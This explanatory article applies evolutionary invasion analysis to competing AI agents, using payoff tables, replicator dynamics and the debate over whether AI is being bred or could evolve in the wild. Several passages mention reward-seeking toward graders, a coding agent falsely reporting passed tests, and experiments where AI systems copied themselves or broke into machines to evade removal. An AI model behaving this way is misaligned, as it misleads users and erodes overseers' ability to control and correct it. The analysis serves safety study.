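# Invasion analysis: predicting whether a new type of AI agent displaces existing ones

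## What an invasion analysis asks, and the four possible results

Invasion analysis is a method from evolutionary biology for predicting whether a few individuals of a new type will increase or die out in a population where other types are already established. The prediction is based on how well the newcomers do against the established types. Biologists use the method to study animals and microbes. It also applies to AI agents, to the extent that people adopt agents that serve them well and drop agents that do not.

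Suppose ten thousand people each use a copy of the same AI agent to buy and sell second-hand goods, and ten of them switch to a new agent. Invasion analysis is used to predict whether the new agent will spread from ten users to a hundred, and then whether everyone will adopt it. Here, an agent type is a model together with its instructions and tools, treated as one strategy that people can copy. The established type is called the resident, and the new one is the entrant. Each deal gives each side a payoff, which is money in this example but could be points or completed work in others. Fitness is the rate at which people copy or adopt a type, and it is distinct from payoff.

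Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was a small market of this kind. For a week, agents traded the belongings of 69 company employees, with no human intervention once trading began. The company ran four versions in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Sellers' earnings depended on which model the buyer's agent used. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from other Opus buyers. Those averages cover different goods, so the size of the difference means little, but a comparison of the same items supports its direction, since Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers.

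The participants hardly noticed the difference between the two agents. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. People who can't tell that their agent is costing them money have little reason to replace it. Most invasion analyses use payoff as a measure of fitness, which could already be a mistake in a market like this one.

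### Why a benchmark score does not settle who spreads

How well a type of agent does can depend on how common it and the other types are. Because of this frequency dependence, looking up which agent is better can't replace an invasion analysis.

Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, measured how a stronger model's advantage changes with its share of the agents. In their game, eleven agents repeatedly choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. They mixed Gemini 3.1 Pro with a weaker model from the same family, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and varied the share of Pro agents. A single Pro agent had a small and noisy advantage. At shares of 18% and 27% the advantage was gone, and at 55% the Pro agents did worse than the weaker ones. Copies of the same model tended to pick the same side, so once there were enough Pro agents, their side was the crowded one.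 This was a small pilot with one pair of models, but even an accurate benchmark score for Gemini 3.1 Pro would not have predicted the reversal.

Hidden-role games show a similar gap. *SocialGym* (2026), a set of multi-agent games for testing language models, includes Werewolf, where a few secret werewolves try to outlast the villagers. Werewolves played by GPT-5-mini won 89% of their games against other models, but 37% when GPT-5-mini also played the villagers, so neither number alone measures its strength as a werewolf. A company choosing an agent for a market where its rivals use other models would care about the first number, but it would need the second to know what happens after those rivals choose the same agent.

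Rating systems such as Elo, the chess rating that researchers also use to rank language models, give each player one number. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) notes that such systems cannot represent relations like those in rock-paper-scissors, where every option beats one rival and loses to another. Even with only two types, a ranking can describe only the outcome in which the higher-rated type replaces the lower, and two of the four results below are different from that.

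The alternative to a single score is a table that gives, for every pairing, the average amount π(i,j) that type i earns against type j. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran price negotiations for nearly this purpose in *The Automated but Risky Game*, with nine models playing buyer and seller in every combination, including against themselves. The seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the discounts obtained by the best and worst buyers differed by only 2.6%, but when it was the buyer, changing the seller moved the discount by up to 14.9%. If every user both buys and sells, as in the second-hand market, π(i,j) can be the average over the two roles. If buyers and sellers are separate groups, each group needs its own table.

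### The two tests

With one resident R and one entrant E, the table has four entries, and the analysis turns them into two differences.

While the entrant is rare, nearly every agent meets residents. An entrant therefore earns π(E,R) and a resident earns π(R,R). The entrant's invasion fitness is the difference:

s(E) = π(E,R) − π(R,R)

If it is positive, the entrant spreads when rare. The entrant's score against its own kind, π(E,E), doesn't affect this, because rare entrants hardly ever meet each other. Strong results in self-play, where copies of one agent fill every position, are therefore not evidence that the agent can spread when rare.

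The reverse test imagines the opposite market, where everyone has switched and a few people go back to the old agent:

s(R) = π(R,E) − π(E,E)

Some studies use only the first test. Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2024), in *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory*, state that a mutant invades and becomes the majority exactly when it earns more against residents than residents earn against each other. This is reasonable in their setting because the mutant differs only slightly from the resident. But two agents built by different companies can differ in every respect, and then the entrant's success while rare is a poor guide to its success when common.

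The signs of the two tests can combine in four ways. When the entrant is less cooperative than the resident, each combination corresponds to a well-known game. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) classifies these games in the same way, by two signs.

| s(E) | s(R) | Result | Game, if the entrant cooperates less |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | − | Displacement: the entrant takes over and the resident disappears | Prisoner's Dilemma |
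| − | + | Repulsion: the entrant dies out | Harmony |
| + | + | Coexistence: each type grows when it is the rare one | Hawk–Dove |
| − | − | Threshold: the entrant fails below a certain share and wins above it | Stag Hunt |

The price effects in *Project Deal* look like displacement. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, or about $2.57 a deal for someone who buys and sells equally often. If that advantage holds against either kind of opponent, s(E) is about +2.57 for Opus entering a Haiku market, and s(R) is about −2.57. Anthropic did not let the estimated seller and buyer effects vary with the opponent, so the constant advantage is partly an assumption. For a few Haiku agents entering an Opus market, the same figures give repulsion. The price advantage that drives the switch to Opus disappears once everyone has switched,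 because any gain to the seller is a loss to the buyer. A full switch might still leave people better off, because Opus agents completed about two more deals each than Haiku agents.

### The balancing share

When the two signs agree, the result depends on how common the entrant is, and one more step gives the share at which the two types do equally well. Let x be the entrant's share of the population, and let agents meet at random. An entrant then meets another entrant with probability x and a resident with probability 1 − x, so the average payoffs are:

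- entrant: x π(E,E) + (1 − x) π(E,R)
- resident: x π(R,E) + (1 − x) π(R,R)

Subtract the second from the first and collect the terms in x and in 1 − x. The entrant's advantage at share x comes out as

g(x) = (1 − x) s(E) − x s(R)

This is a straight line. It starts at s(E) when the entrant is absent and ends at −s(R) when the entrant is everywhere. Setting it to zero gives the balancing share:

x* = s(E) / (s(E) + s(R))

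When the signs differ, the line never crosses zero between 0 and 1, so the formula gives a share below 0 or above 1, which is meaningless.

In this example, the entrant bargains hard. Two old agents earn $10 each from a typical deal. When a new agent meets an old one, the old one gives way, so the new agent gets $11 and the old one gets $9. Two new agents often refuse to compromise and lose the sale, so they average only $6 each. (Zhu and colleagues found that this kind of deadlock was one of the risks in their negotiations.) Then s(E) = 11 − 10 = 1 and s(R) = 9 − 6 = 3. Both are positive, so the types coexist, and x* = 1/(1 + 3) = 25%. The balance is stable because the new agent earns more and spreads when its share is below 25%, and the old one does when the new agent's share is above 25%.

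Everyone earned $10 before the new agent arrived, but at the balance both types earn $9.75. All users end up slightly poorer, even though each one who switched had a good reason to do so at the time.

The result changes if the new agent makes offers in a richer format that only other new agents can read. Two new agents find better bargains and earn $12 each, while an old agent and a new one earn only $9 each. Here s(E) = 9 − 10 = −1 and s(R) = 9 − 12 = −3. The formula again gives a balance at 25%, but this one is unstable. At a 20% share, the entrant earns $9.60 against the resident's $9.80, so its share falls. At 30%, it earns $9.90 against $9.70, and its share grows until everyone uses it. The ten early adopters in a market of ten thousand would give up the new agent, even though a complete switch would leave every user $2 a deal better off.

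A low threshold still gives the entrant an advantage. With a threshold of 25%, the entrant wins from a larger range of starting shares than the existing type does, which *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) calls being risk dominant. A new type of animal usually starts rare, but a company can put a new software agent above the threshold overnight by making it the default for a third of the market, without the agent passing any invasion test. The result in this pattern therefore depends on how the entrant arrives as much as on its payoffs.

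The minority-side game also has a balancing share, although eleven agents play it at once. In Chong and colleagues' mathematical model, the weaker agents lean predictably to one side with strength 2ε, and the stronger agents move against that lean with strength 2q − 1. The stronger agents' advantage disappears when their share reaches 2ε/(2ε + 2q − 1). This is the same formula with different letters, because each group's pull again changes linearly with its share. The paper's illustrative strengths, 0.2 and 0.6, happen to give 25% again. For the actual AI models, the predicted share was 14% and the measured share was about 13%. The agreement is weaker than it looks because, with so few agents, the prediction had a 95% range of 7% to 25%.

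Group games usually need more than a table of pairwise payoffs. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), agents play in groups of six, so a type's payoff is an average over all possible mixtures of the two types in a group.

### How fast shares change

The signs give the direction of change. For the speed, the standard model is the replicator equation. In words, a type's share grows at a rate equal to its current share times the amount by which its payoff exceeds the population average. In symbols, for type i with share xᵢ and payoff πᵢ, and with π̄ for the average payoff of the whole population:

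dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (πᵢ − π̄)

For one entrant and one resident this becomes

dx/dt = x (1 − x) [(1 − x) s(E) − x s(R)]

and the square bracket is the advantage g(x) from above. The equation does not require anything to breed. Traulsen and Hauert derive it from reproduction in proportion to fitness, and equally from people who imitate better performers with a probability proportional to the expected gain. The second reading is the one that suits AI agents. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) applies the equation directly to language models: its researchers had agents with three different personas play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, averaged the payoffs into a three-by-three table, and traced which personas would grow from each starting mix.

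The factor x(1 − x) makes early growth slow in absolute terms, however good the entrant is. This growth is easiest to follow through the odds, x/(1 − x). While the entrant is rare, the logarithm of its odds rises by s(E) per unit of time. Suppose the advantage is 0.1 per week, so the entrant's odds grow by about 10% each week. (Converting dollars per deal into growth per week requires an assumption about how readily users switch.) Growing from 0.1% to 1% of the market, or from ten users to a hundred, multiplies the odds by 10.1. The natural logarithm of 10.1 is 2.31, so this takes 2.31/0.1, or about 23 weeks. If the advantage held steady, the entrant would reach half the market 46 weeks later. An adoption chart for the first few months would look nearly flat, and readers could easily mistake this for failure.

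Real advantages vary from week to week, so the average payoff can be misleading. Because growth multiplies, the quantity to average is the logarithm of relative fitness. Suppose an entrant's odds double in good weeks and fall to 40% of their previous value in bad ones, and the two are equally common. The average weekly factor is 1.2, which suggests growth. But one good week and one bad week together multiply the odds by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so over time they fall by about 11% a week. Kroumi (2026), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Stability under Random Payoffs*, uses this averaged logarithm as the invasion exponent, the version of s(E) for a changing environment. He proves that in a very large population an entrant with a positive exponent is certain to escape rarity. He also warns that an entrant can escape rarity without taking over, as the hard bargainer stuck at 25% shows. In a market of a few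 hundred users, even escaping rarity is not certain, because bad luck can wipe out a favoured entrant while it is still rare.

### Evolutionary stability and the origin of the method

Invasion analysis began with the question of why so many fights between animals of the same species stop short of serious injury. Male snakes of many species, for example, wrestle without using their fangs. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The logic of Animal Conflict*, simulated 2,000 contests for every pairing of five fighting strategies and tabulated the average payoffs. They used the table to check, for each strategy, whether a rare mutant would do better in a population that otherwise used that strategy. The textbook chapter *Replicator Dynamics* credits the replicator equation to Taylor and Jonker in 1978. Metz, Nisbet and Geritz (1992), in *How Should We Define ‘Fitness’ for General Ecological Scenarios?*,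 generalized the test by defining fitness as a rare newcomer's long-run growth rate in the conditions that the resident sets, a definition that also covers fluctuating populations. They described evolution as a sequence in which each successful invader becomes the next resident. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, applied evolutionary dynamics to AI, ranking artificial agents by their long-term survival against one another.

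In the 1973 table, a Hawk always fights dangerously, while a Mouse never does and runs when attacked. Among Mice, a Hawk earns 80.0 and a Mouse earns 29.0, so s(Hawk) = 51. Among Hawks, a Mouse earns 19.5 and a Hawk earns −19.5, so s(Mouse) = 39. Both values are positive, so each strategy can invade the other. With only these two strategies present, the population would settle at 51/90, or about 57% Hawks.

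Maynard Smith and Price were looking for something firmer than a mixture, a strategy that no rare alternative can invade. They called it evolutionarily stable. For a resident R to qualify, one of two conditions has to hold against every possible entrant E:

1. π(R,R) > π(E,R), so that s(E) is negative; or
2. π(R,R) = π(E,R) and π(R,E) > π(E,E), so that the entrant ties against residents and loses ground as soon as entrants begin to meet each other.

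Retaliator, which fights harmlessly unless attacked and then hits back, fails the second condition, although "The Logic of Animal Conflict" named it as evolutionarily stable. A Mouse among Retaliators earns 29.0, the same as a Retaliator, and the two also tie among Mice. Selection therefore doesn't remove Mice, and they can build up by chance. Once these harmless Mice pass 7% of the population, they allow an exploitative strategy, Prober-Retaliator, to do better than Retaliator. Prober-Retaliator occasionally tries a dangerous move and keeps going if the opponent doesn't hit back.

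Ties are also hard to recognise in data. Kroumi shows that when an entrant ties at first and then loses under the second condition, its share shrinks in inverse proportion to time, far more slowly than the usual exponential decline. A type whose adoption seems only to drift may therefore be one that selection is removing.

The definition requires a resident to resist every possible entrant, which no one can test for AI agents. An analyst can only show that a resident resists the entrants on some list. Stability also applies only to rare entrants. In the offer-format example, the old agent is evolutionarily stable against the new one, but it still loses to a rival that arrives with 30% of the market.

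### Social dilemmas

Stability does not guarantee a good result. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by taking more or giving less, but all lose if everyone does so. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which the players are clients of AI advisers. If both clients cooperate, each gets −2, and if both defect, each gets −4. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −5.

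When a defecting agent enters a market of cooperators, its invasion fitness is 0 − (−2) = 2. The reverse test, with a cooperator entering a market of defectors, gives −5 − (−4) = −1, so the result is displacement. When defectors hold 10% of the market, they average −0.4 and the cooperators average −2.3. After the takeover, every agent gets −4, compared with −2 at the start.

Shaki and colleagues reach the same two averages, −0.4 and −2.3, but in their model the split can last. The 90% and the 10% are the clients of two AI providers, and each provider chooses its instructions to suit its market share. The large provider tells its clients to cooperate because they mostly meet each other, while the small one tells its clients to defect because they mostly meet the large provider's clients. An invasion analysis assumes that a type behaves the same way at 90% as at 10%. If a developer retunes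 its agent as the agent spreads, the payoff table changes and the analyst has to measure it again.

The donation game, a simpler social dilemma, shows how little the shared loss affects invasion. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by c and raises its partner's by a larger amount b, while defecting changes neither. Cooperators earn b − c from each other. A rare defector among them earns b, so its invasion fitness is b − (b − c) = c. A rare cooperator among defectors has invasion fitness −c. Defectors keep the same advantage c at every share of the population, so b doesn't affect how fast they take over. With c = 1, they spread at the same speed whether the payoff per agent falls from 4 to 0 (b = 5) or from 49 to 0 (b = 50).

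## Choosing the types, the copying rule and the measure of success

To analyze AI agents this way, the analyst has to decide what the types are, how they spread and how to measure success, and these choices can change which agent appears to win. The choices are easier for a biologist studying how snakes fight. Each type is an inherited way of fighting, snakes copy it by reproducing, and success is the number of offspring.

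For example, a new coding agent that tests its work before returning it might enter a market where the established agent doesn't test its work.

### What counts as a type

The new agent consists of model weights (the numbers that a company sets by training), a system prompt (instructions the model receives before every request), tools, and the product around them. Suppose the product has 30% of the market and its developer replaces the model overnight. An analyst who counts products sees no change, while one who counts weights sees one type fall from 30% to zero and another replace it, even though no user chose the change.

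Now suppose a rival adds "run the tests first" to its own system prompt. The new product loses its advantage and may stop growing, while the instruction that made it better spreads to the whole market. Users' habits can spread as well. Some people read every change a coding agent proposes, and others accept everything. If the second habit becomes more common, users will accept more faulty code, even if each agent's market share stays the same.

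*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a similar case in web browsers. Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Edge counts as a competitor of Chrome if the type is the product, but as another copy of the same type if the type is the underlying code.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes markets of twenty agents that answered arithmetic questions. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts. Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in one market and fell from 37% to 10% in another. An analyst who defined types by model would have seen neither change in the type shares, because a single type would have held 100% throughout.

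The previous section defined a type as a model with its instructions and tools. This suits most deployed agents, because people usually adopt the three as a package. If a developer changes one part and the agent's behaviour changes, the result is a new entrant with its own payoffs. It is difficult for outsiders to tell when such changes happened. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records of their prompts, memory, tools and model versions. They want the records for safety audits, but an analyst could also use them to tell when one type ended and the next began.

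### Who does the copying

Suppose the new coding agent solves 60% of its tasks at $3 a task, and the established one solves 50% at $1. An employee whose company pays the bill will probably prefer the new agent. The company may not, because each solved task costs it $5 with the new agent and $2 with the old one. But if every failure also takes up $30 of an engineer's time, the new agent is cheaper, at an average of $15 per attempted task compared with $16. So the new agent's invasion fitness can be positive if employees choose the agent, but negative if the finance department chooses it by cost per solved task.

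Rival developers can also copy an agent, but they copy the parts they can see and expect to sell. They might copy the testing step, or only the reassuring message that all tests have passed. Hendrycks points out that people may also adopt a product merely because it appears useful.

The last possibility is software that copies itself. Its fitness would be the number of copies it makes and keeps running. Solving 60% of coding tasks would matter only if that helped the software get more machines.

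### What to count

Different measures of success can give opposite results from the same facts. Suppose a new agent starts with 100 of 1,000 users, the rest use an established agent, and every user gives their agent 20 tasks a month. A month later, ten of the new agent's users have gone back to the established one, but the remaining 90 give it 30 tasks each. Its developer has also cut the price from $3 a task to $1, the same as the established agent's. Throughout, the new agent uses three times as much computing power per task as the established one. Its share of users and revenue has fallen, while its share of tasks and computing power has risen.

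| New agent's share of | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Tasks | 10.0% | 12.9% |
| Computing power | 25.0% | 30.8% |
| Revenue | 25.0% | 12.9% |

The new agent is spreading by two of these measures and dying out by the other two. The right measure depends on how agents are copied. If users switch one at a time, the analyst should count users. If a firm divides a fixed amount of computing power among its agents, the analyst should track each agent's share of it. If developers spend their earnings on expanding the agents that sold, revenue matters most. Someone who wants to know how much untested code is entering the world's software should count tasks, but an agent's share of tasks can grow without anyone switching to it, because its existing users are busier.

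### Three copying rules

Under the replicator equation, doubling a type's advantage doubles its growth rate, and any deficit shrinks its share. The equation has no randomness and produces no new types, so it suits large populations with a fixed list of types.

Pairwise imitation starts from individual decisions. A user looks at another user, chosen at random, and compares payoffs. If the other earns Δ more, the first user switches to the other's type with probability

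1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

where β is the selection strength, or how closely switching follows payoff. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss. Users sometimes switch to a worse type, which happens in real markets too, and a low β makes such mistakes common.

The table gives the values for Δ = 1. The last column applies to a large population in which each user makes one comparison per round and the advantage stays constant.

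| β | Chance of switching to the better type | Chance of switching to the worse type | Rounds for the better type to grow from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 92 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 10 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 4.6 |

The times depend on the difference between the two chances. This difference equals tanh(βΔ/2) and replaces the payoff advantage in the replicator equation. For small β it is close to βΔ/2, so the better type spreads as in the replicator equation, but more slowly. For large β it levels off near 1. At β = 10, an advantage of 10 spreads hardly any faster than an advantage of 1, because with an advantage of 1 nearly everyone who sees the better type already switches to it.

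β also depends on the unit of payoff. A β of 1 per dollar is a β of 0.01 per cent, so a value taken from another study means nothing without its unit.

The two rules agree on which type grows when payoffs are steady, but they can disagree when payoffs vary from one job to the next. Suppose the new coding agent saves 20 hours on one project in ten and nothing on the others, while the established agent saves one hour on every project. The new agent saves two hours on average against one, so it grows under the replicator equation. Now suppose users compare a single recent project, with β = 10 per hour. Nine times out of ten, the new agent has saved nothing, so its user switches to the established agent, and the established agent's user doesn't switch. The new agent's share shrinks quickly despite its higher average. At β = 0.1 it grows slowly, because users respond much more strongly to the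 rare 20-hour saving than to the frequent one-hour deficit. An analyst who uses pairwise imitation therefore needs to know whether users compare long-run averages or single recent results.

Pilgrim and colleagues instead removed agents that went bankrupt, meaning their balance fell below zero. They gave each agent 1,000 units to start and paid it 100 for any answer. In the first market, they fined it 500 for a wrong answer. In the second, they ignored mistakes but charged 1 unit for every token of output (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). To replace a bankrupt agent, they picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had the model rewrite that survivor's system prompt with variations.

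Under these rules, an agent in the first market breaks even if it gets 80% of its answers right. At the start, the average agent got 37% right and lost 215 units a round, so it could be expected to last about five rounds. In the second market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer. The average there fell from 309 tokens to 160, so the typical agent was still losing 60 units a round at the end. At that rate, an agent with a full balance survives for about 17 rounds.

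The bankruptcy rule removes agents based on their absolute earnings, while the other two rules compare agents' earnings with each other. If running costs are $8 a deal, a type that earns $9 a deal and a type that earns $10 both stay solvent, and the first goes bankrupt only if costs rise above $9. While it is solvent, it can lose ground only through the choice of whom to copy when a place becomes free. An agent that loses money can also survive for years if its starting balance is large enough.

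A bankruptcy rule also needs stable conditions. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes agents that bid for the right to work on a task, and proves that bankruptcy pushes the surviving bids towards the true value of the work. The proof assumes that the same kind of task keeps recurring and that its payoffs don't drift. If an agent's tasks change every few months, its balance partly reflects how well it did on tasks that no longer exist.

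Copying may itself change the types, whichever rule an analyst picks. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a third condition without payments. Each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs this could be chance, but it could also mean that the model tends to write more careful prompts when asked for a variation. Compared with this baseline, selection contributed less to the first market's accuracy than the rise from 37% to 94% suggests. Lineages also died out without selection. On average, only 6.7 of the 20 founding prompts had descendants at the end, so a shrinking variety of agents is weak evidence that the survivors were better.

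### Selection during training

Reinforcement learning is another kind of selection, and it shapes an agent before a company releases it. A model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In this case, the types are behaviours within one model, such as checking an answer or guessing, and the copying is a change to the model's weights.

The same mathematics can describe both kinds. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a replicator equation to predict how behaviours change during reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at each task, and training shifts it towards the attempts that scored better than the rest of their group. The prediction is based on how common a behaviour is and how much better than average it scores, both measured before this training begins. The researchers fitted the equation's one learning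 constant to a single run and compared predicted with actual gains across 318 runs. The equation also accurately predicted how far misbehaviour would fall when they changed the reward.

For the average reward R, their equation is

dR/dt = κη σ_R

where κη is the learning constant and σ_R is the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task. Once all attempts score the same, improvement stops. Just as in a market, selection needs variety to work on.

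Training and the market can favour opposite behaviours, because graders and customers may reward different things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) hypothesises that reinforcement learning is the main reason models come to aim at whatever the grader rewards, since tracking the grader is a reliable way to score well under almost any scoring scheme. The researchers set out to test this on four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. Earlier work on the same run had found that the model reasoned more about its grader as training went on. If a coding agent learns in this way to write code that passes the grader's tests but does little else, its customers may switch to a rival, so the behaviour spreads in training and declines in the market. The reverse can happen if customers like flattery and the grader penalises it.

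An invasion analysis of deployed agents treats their types as fixed after training. It can predict which of two released agents will spread, but not how the next training run will change either one. Training restarts with each new model, and the developer can change the reward between models. A trait can therefore become more common across a market because users moved to agents that had it or because developers trained it into all of them, and an analyst should check which happened.

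### Does evolutionary reasoning apply at all?

Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection applies to AI agents. He relies on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents meet the first condition because companies build different ones for different purposes. They meet the second without having offspring, because developers who reuse an architecture or a dataset carry features over from one system to the next. For the third, he defines an AI system's fitness as how much it propagates, and notes that firms copy designs that sell.

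He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so he expects the first agent to win more often. He thinks the most influential agents will be selfish if competition between companies and between countries is strong enough to override safety measures.

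In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals because breeders kept aggressive dogs from reproducing. They accuse Hendrycks of establishing natural selection in a minimal sense, which includes breeding, and then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection in the wild. They think the result of selection depends on who controls reproduction. They call a population domesticated if people decide which members get copied, and feral if it escapes that control.

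They caution that a domesticated system need not be safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could breed AI systems to kill. They agree with Hendrycks that advanced AI systems reproducing without supervision would be a grave danger, and they allow that competition between companies can lead to results no company intended.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, draw nearly the same distinction in *Evolvable AI*, published in April in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In their "breeder" scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In their "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. They warn that AI may move from the first to the second. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre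 for Ecological Research, explains the reason by comparing AI with farm animals. Farmers selected for traits that had no effect on their ability to control the animals, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which may make systems harder to control. Any imperfect attempt at control also favours systems that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the three authors also concede that AI under breeder-like control is less likely to cause a catastrophe. They disagree with Boudry mostly about how near the ecosystem scenario is.

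Boudry answered Müller and colleagues in a letter to the same journal, a condensed version of his essay. They argue that thousands of users, hobbyists and competitors now choose which AI systems to copy and modify, and they compare this to an ecology. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Medieval farmers produced crop varieties without any central plan, and people's different tastes in dogs led to many breeds instead of one dangerous type. Müller and colleagues also offer the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code, as a sign of things to come. Boudry counts this as breeding too, because people chose the coding tests that determine which versions survive.

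This is a good answer to the claim that AI is already evolving blindly, but it does less to show that the results will be good. In the hard-bargaining example of the previous section, users switched for sound reasons and everyone ended up slightly poorer. Each user was a breeder in Boudry's sense, but nobody selected for that outcome. Having many selectors also doesn't create varied selection pressures if they all care about the same thing, such as price. When Pilgrim and colleagues charged for tokens, accuracy fell to 10%, although their rules put no price on accuracy.

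In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry defend their position that even breeding can go wrong. Developers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour miss rare failures. A simple calculation supports them. If an agent does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, a developer who tests it on 10,000 has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and developers can't select against a fault they haven't seen. Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other machines to do so. They admit that evolution did not produce these abilities, but argue that they could make the ecosystem scenario possible.

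Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that breeders will have to work from behaviour alone, but notes that dog breeders did so for millennia. The comparison is limited, because a dog breeder who misses a rare fault has a few bad dogs, while a software company may sell the same fault to millions of people at once. He also argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, since its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works. This is doubtful for agents in a market. If customers keep a coding agent because it falsely reports that its tests have passed, its market share depends on deceiving them. Pilgrim and colleagues found that prompts evolved even though the agents were never told how the market paid and had no feedback or memory.

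The two sides now agree on a lot. Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because someone releases them, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He expects a long arms race, like the one against computer viruses, in which people are never finally defeated.

### Telling the two scenarios apart

Rana and Singh find the breeder–ecosystem distinction useful but too vague to regulate by. They list five things to check in an AI system:

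- whether it can create new instances of itself
- whether its prompts, memories or code persist from one version to the next
- whether anything varies them
- whether rewards or markets select among the variants
- whether it has access to browsers, cloud computers or other parts of the outside world

Most of these are also present in ordinary breeding. A company that rewrites its coding agent's prompt every week, keeps the version that sells best and lets the agent browse the web meets the last four. Self-copying comes closer to separating the scenarios, but only if it happens without anyone's approval, since a coding agent may start copies of itself because its user asked for them. These observations would be more decisive:

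| Observation | If people are breeding the agents | If the agents are evolving in the wild |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves new copies | A user or company that could refuse | Nobody |
| What happens when the developer and users withdraw a type | Its share falls to zero | Copies keep running and spreading |
| Which variants last | Those that do well in tests or with buyers | Those that obtain machines and avoid deletion |
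| What repeated attempts at removal do | The type disappears | The remaining copies become harder to remove |

The last row is the strongest evidence, because resistance that grows over several rounds of removal shows that selection is at work, while a single escape shows only that an agent could get out. The self-copying experiments that Müller and colleagues cite are relevant to the first row, but they show only that agents can copy themselves, not that a population sustains itself this way.

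An invasion analysis can handle both agents that people choose and agents that copy themselves, but fitness must be defined differently for each. When people choose the agents, fitness depends on their criteria, and a company or regulator can change those criteria or withdraw a successful type. The fitness of self-copying agents would be the rate at which copies appear minus the rate at which people delete them.

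## Building a payoff table from agents' play

Both invasion tests use the table of average payoffs, π(i,j). An analyst can't work out these averages for real agents from the rules of a game, so the agents have to play while the analyst records what they earn. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) traces such tables to studies of automated bidding and pricing around 2001 and 2002, some of which simulated up to twenty agents with a choice of three strategies.

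### The procedure

1. List the types, and record the model version, instructions and tools of each.
2. Play every pairing, including each type against itself. For k types there are k(k + 1)/2 pairings, so three types need six and nine types need 45. Play each pairing many times, and swap the seats halfway.
3. Average the payoffs of each type in each pairing, using one unit throughout, such as points per round or dollars per deal.
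4. Resample the games to get error bars. If a pairing has 15 recorded games, draw 15 of them at random, allowing the same game to come up more than once. Do this for every pairing, recompute the table, and repeat a few thousand times.
5. Read off who invades whom. With earners in rows and opponents in columns, the diagonal holds each type's payoff against its own kind. In each column, subtract the diagonal entry from the others. A positive difference means that the row's type can invade the column's type. Do the same for every resampled table and count how often each difference is positive.

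Swapping seats matters because the first player can have an advantage that doesn't come from its model. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, paired four models in a game where both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. In eleven of the twelve seatings, the models settled mostly or entirely on the outcome that favoured the first player. An analyst who always seated the same model first would have wrongly attributed this advantage to the model.

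Analysts can also run fewer games if they remove the effects of luck that the agents don't control. Wellman and colleagues describe a simulated supply chain in which each game took seven hours of computing and random consumer demand affected every agent's profits. Adjusting the profits for demand cut the number of games needed by up to half. In a market for second-hand goods, an analyst could have both types of agent sell the same items.

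### Why self-play is not enough

Self-play fills in only the diagonal of the table. An entrant's invasion fitness also depends on an off-diagonal entry, so self-play can't determine even its sign.

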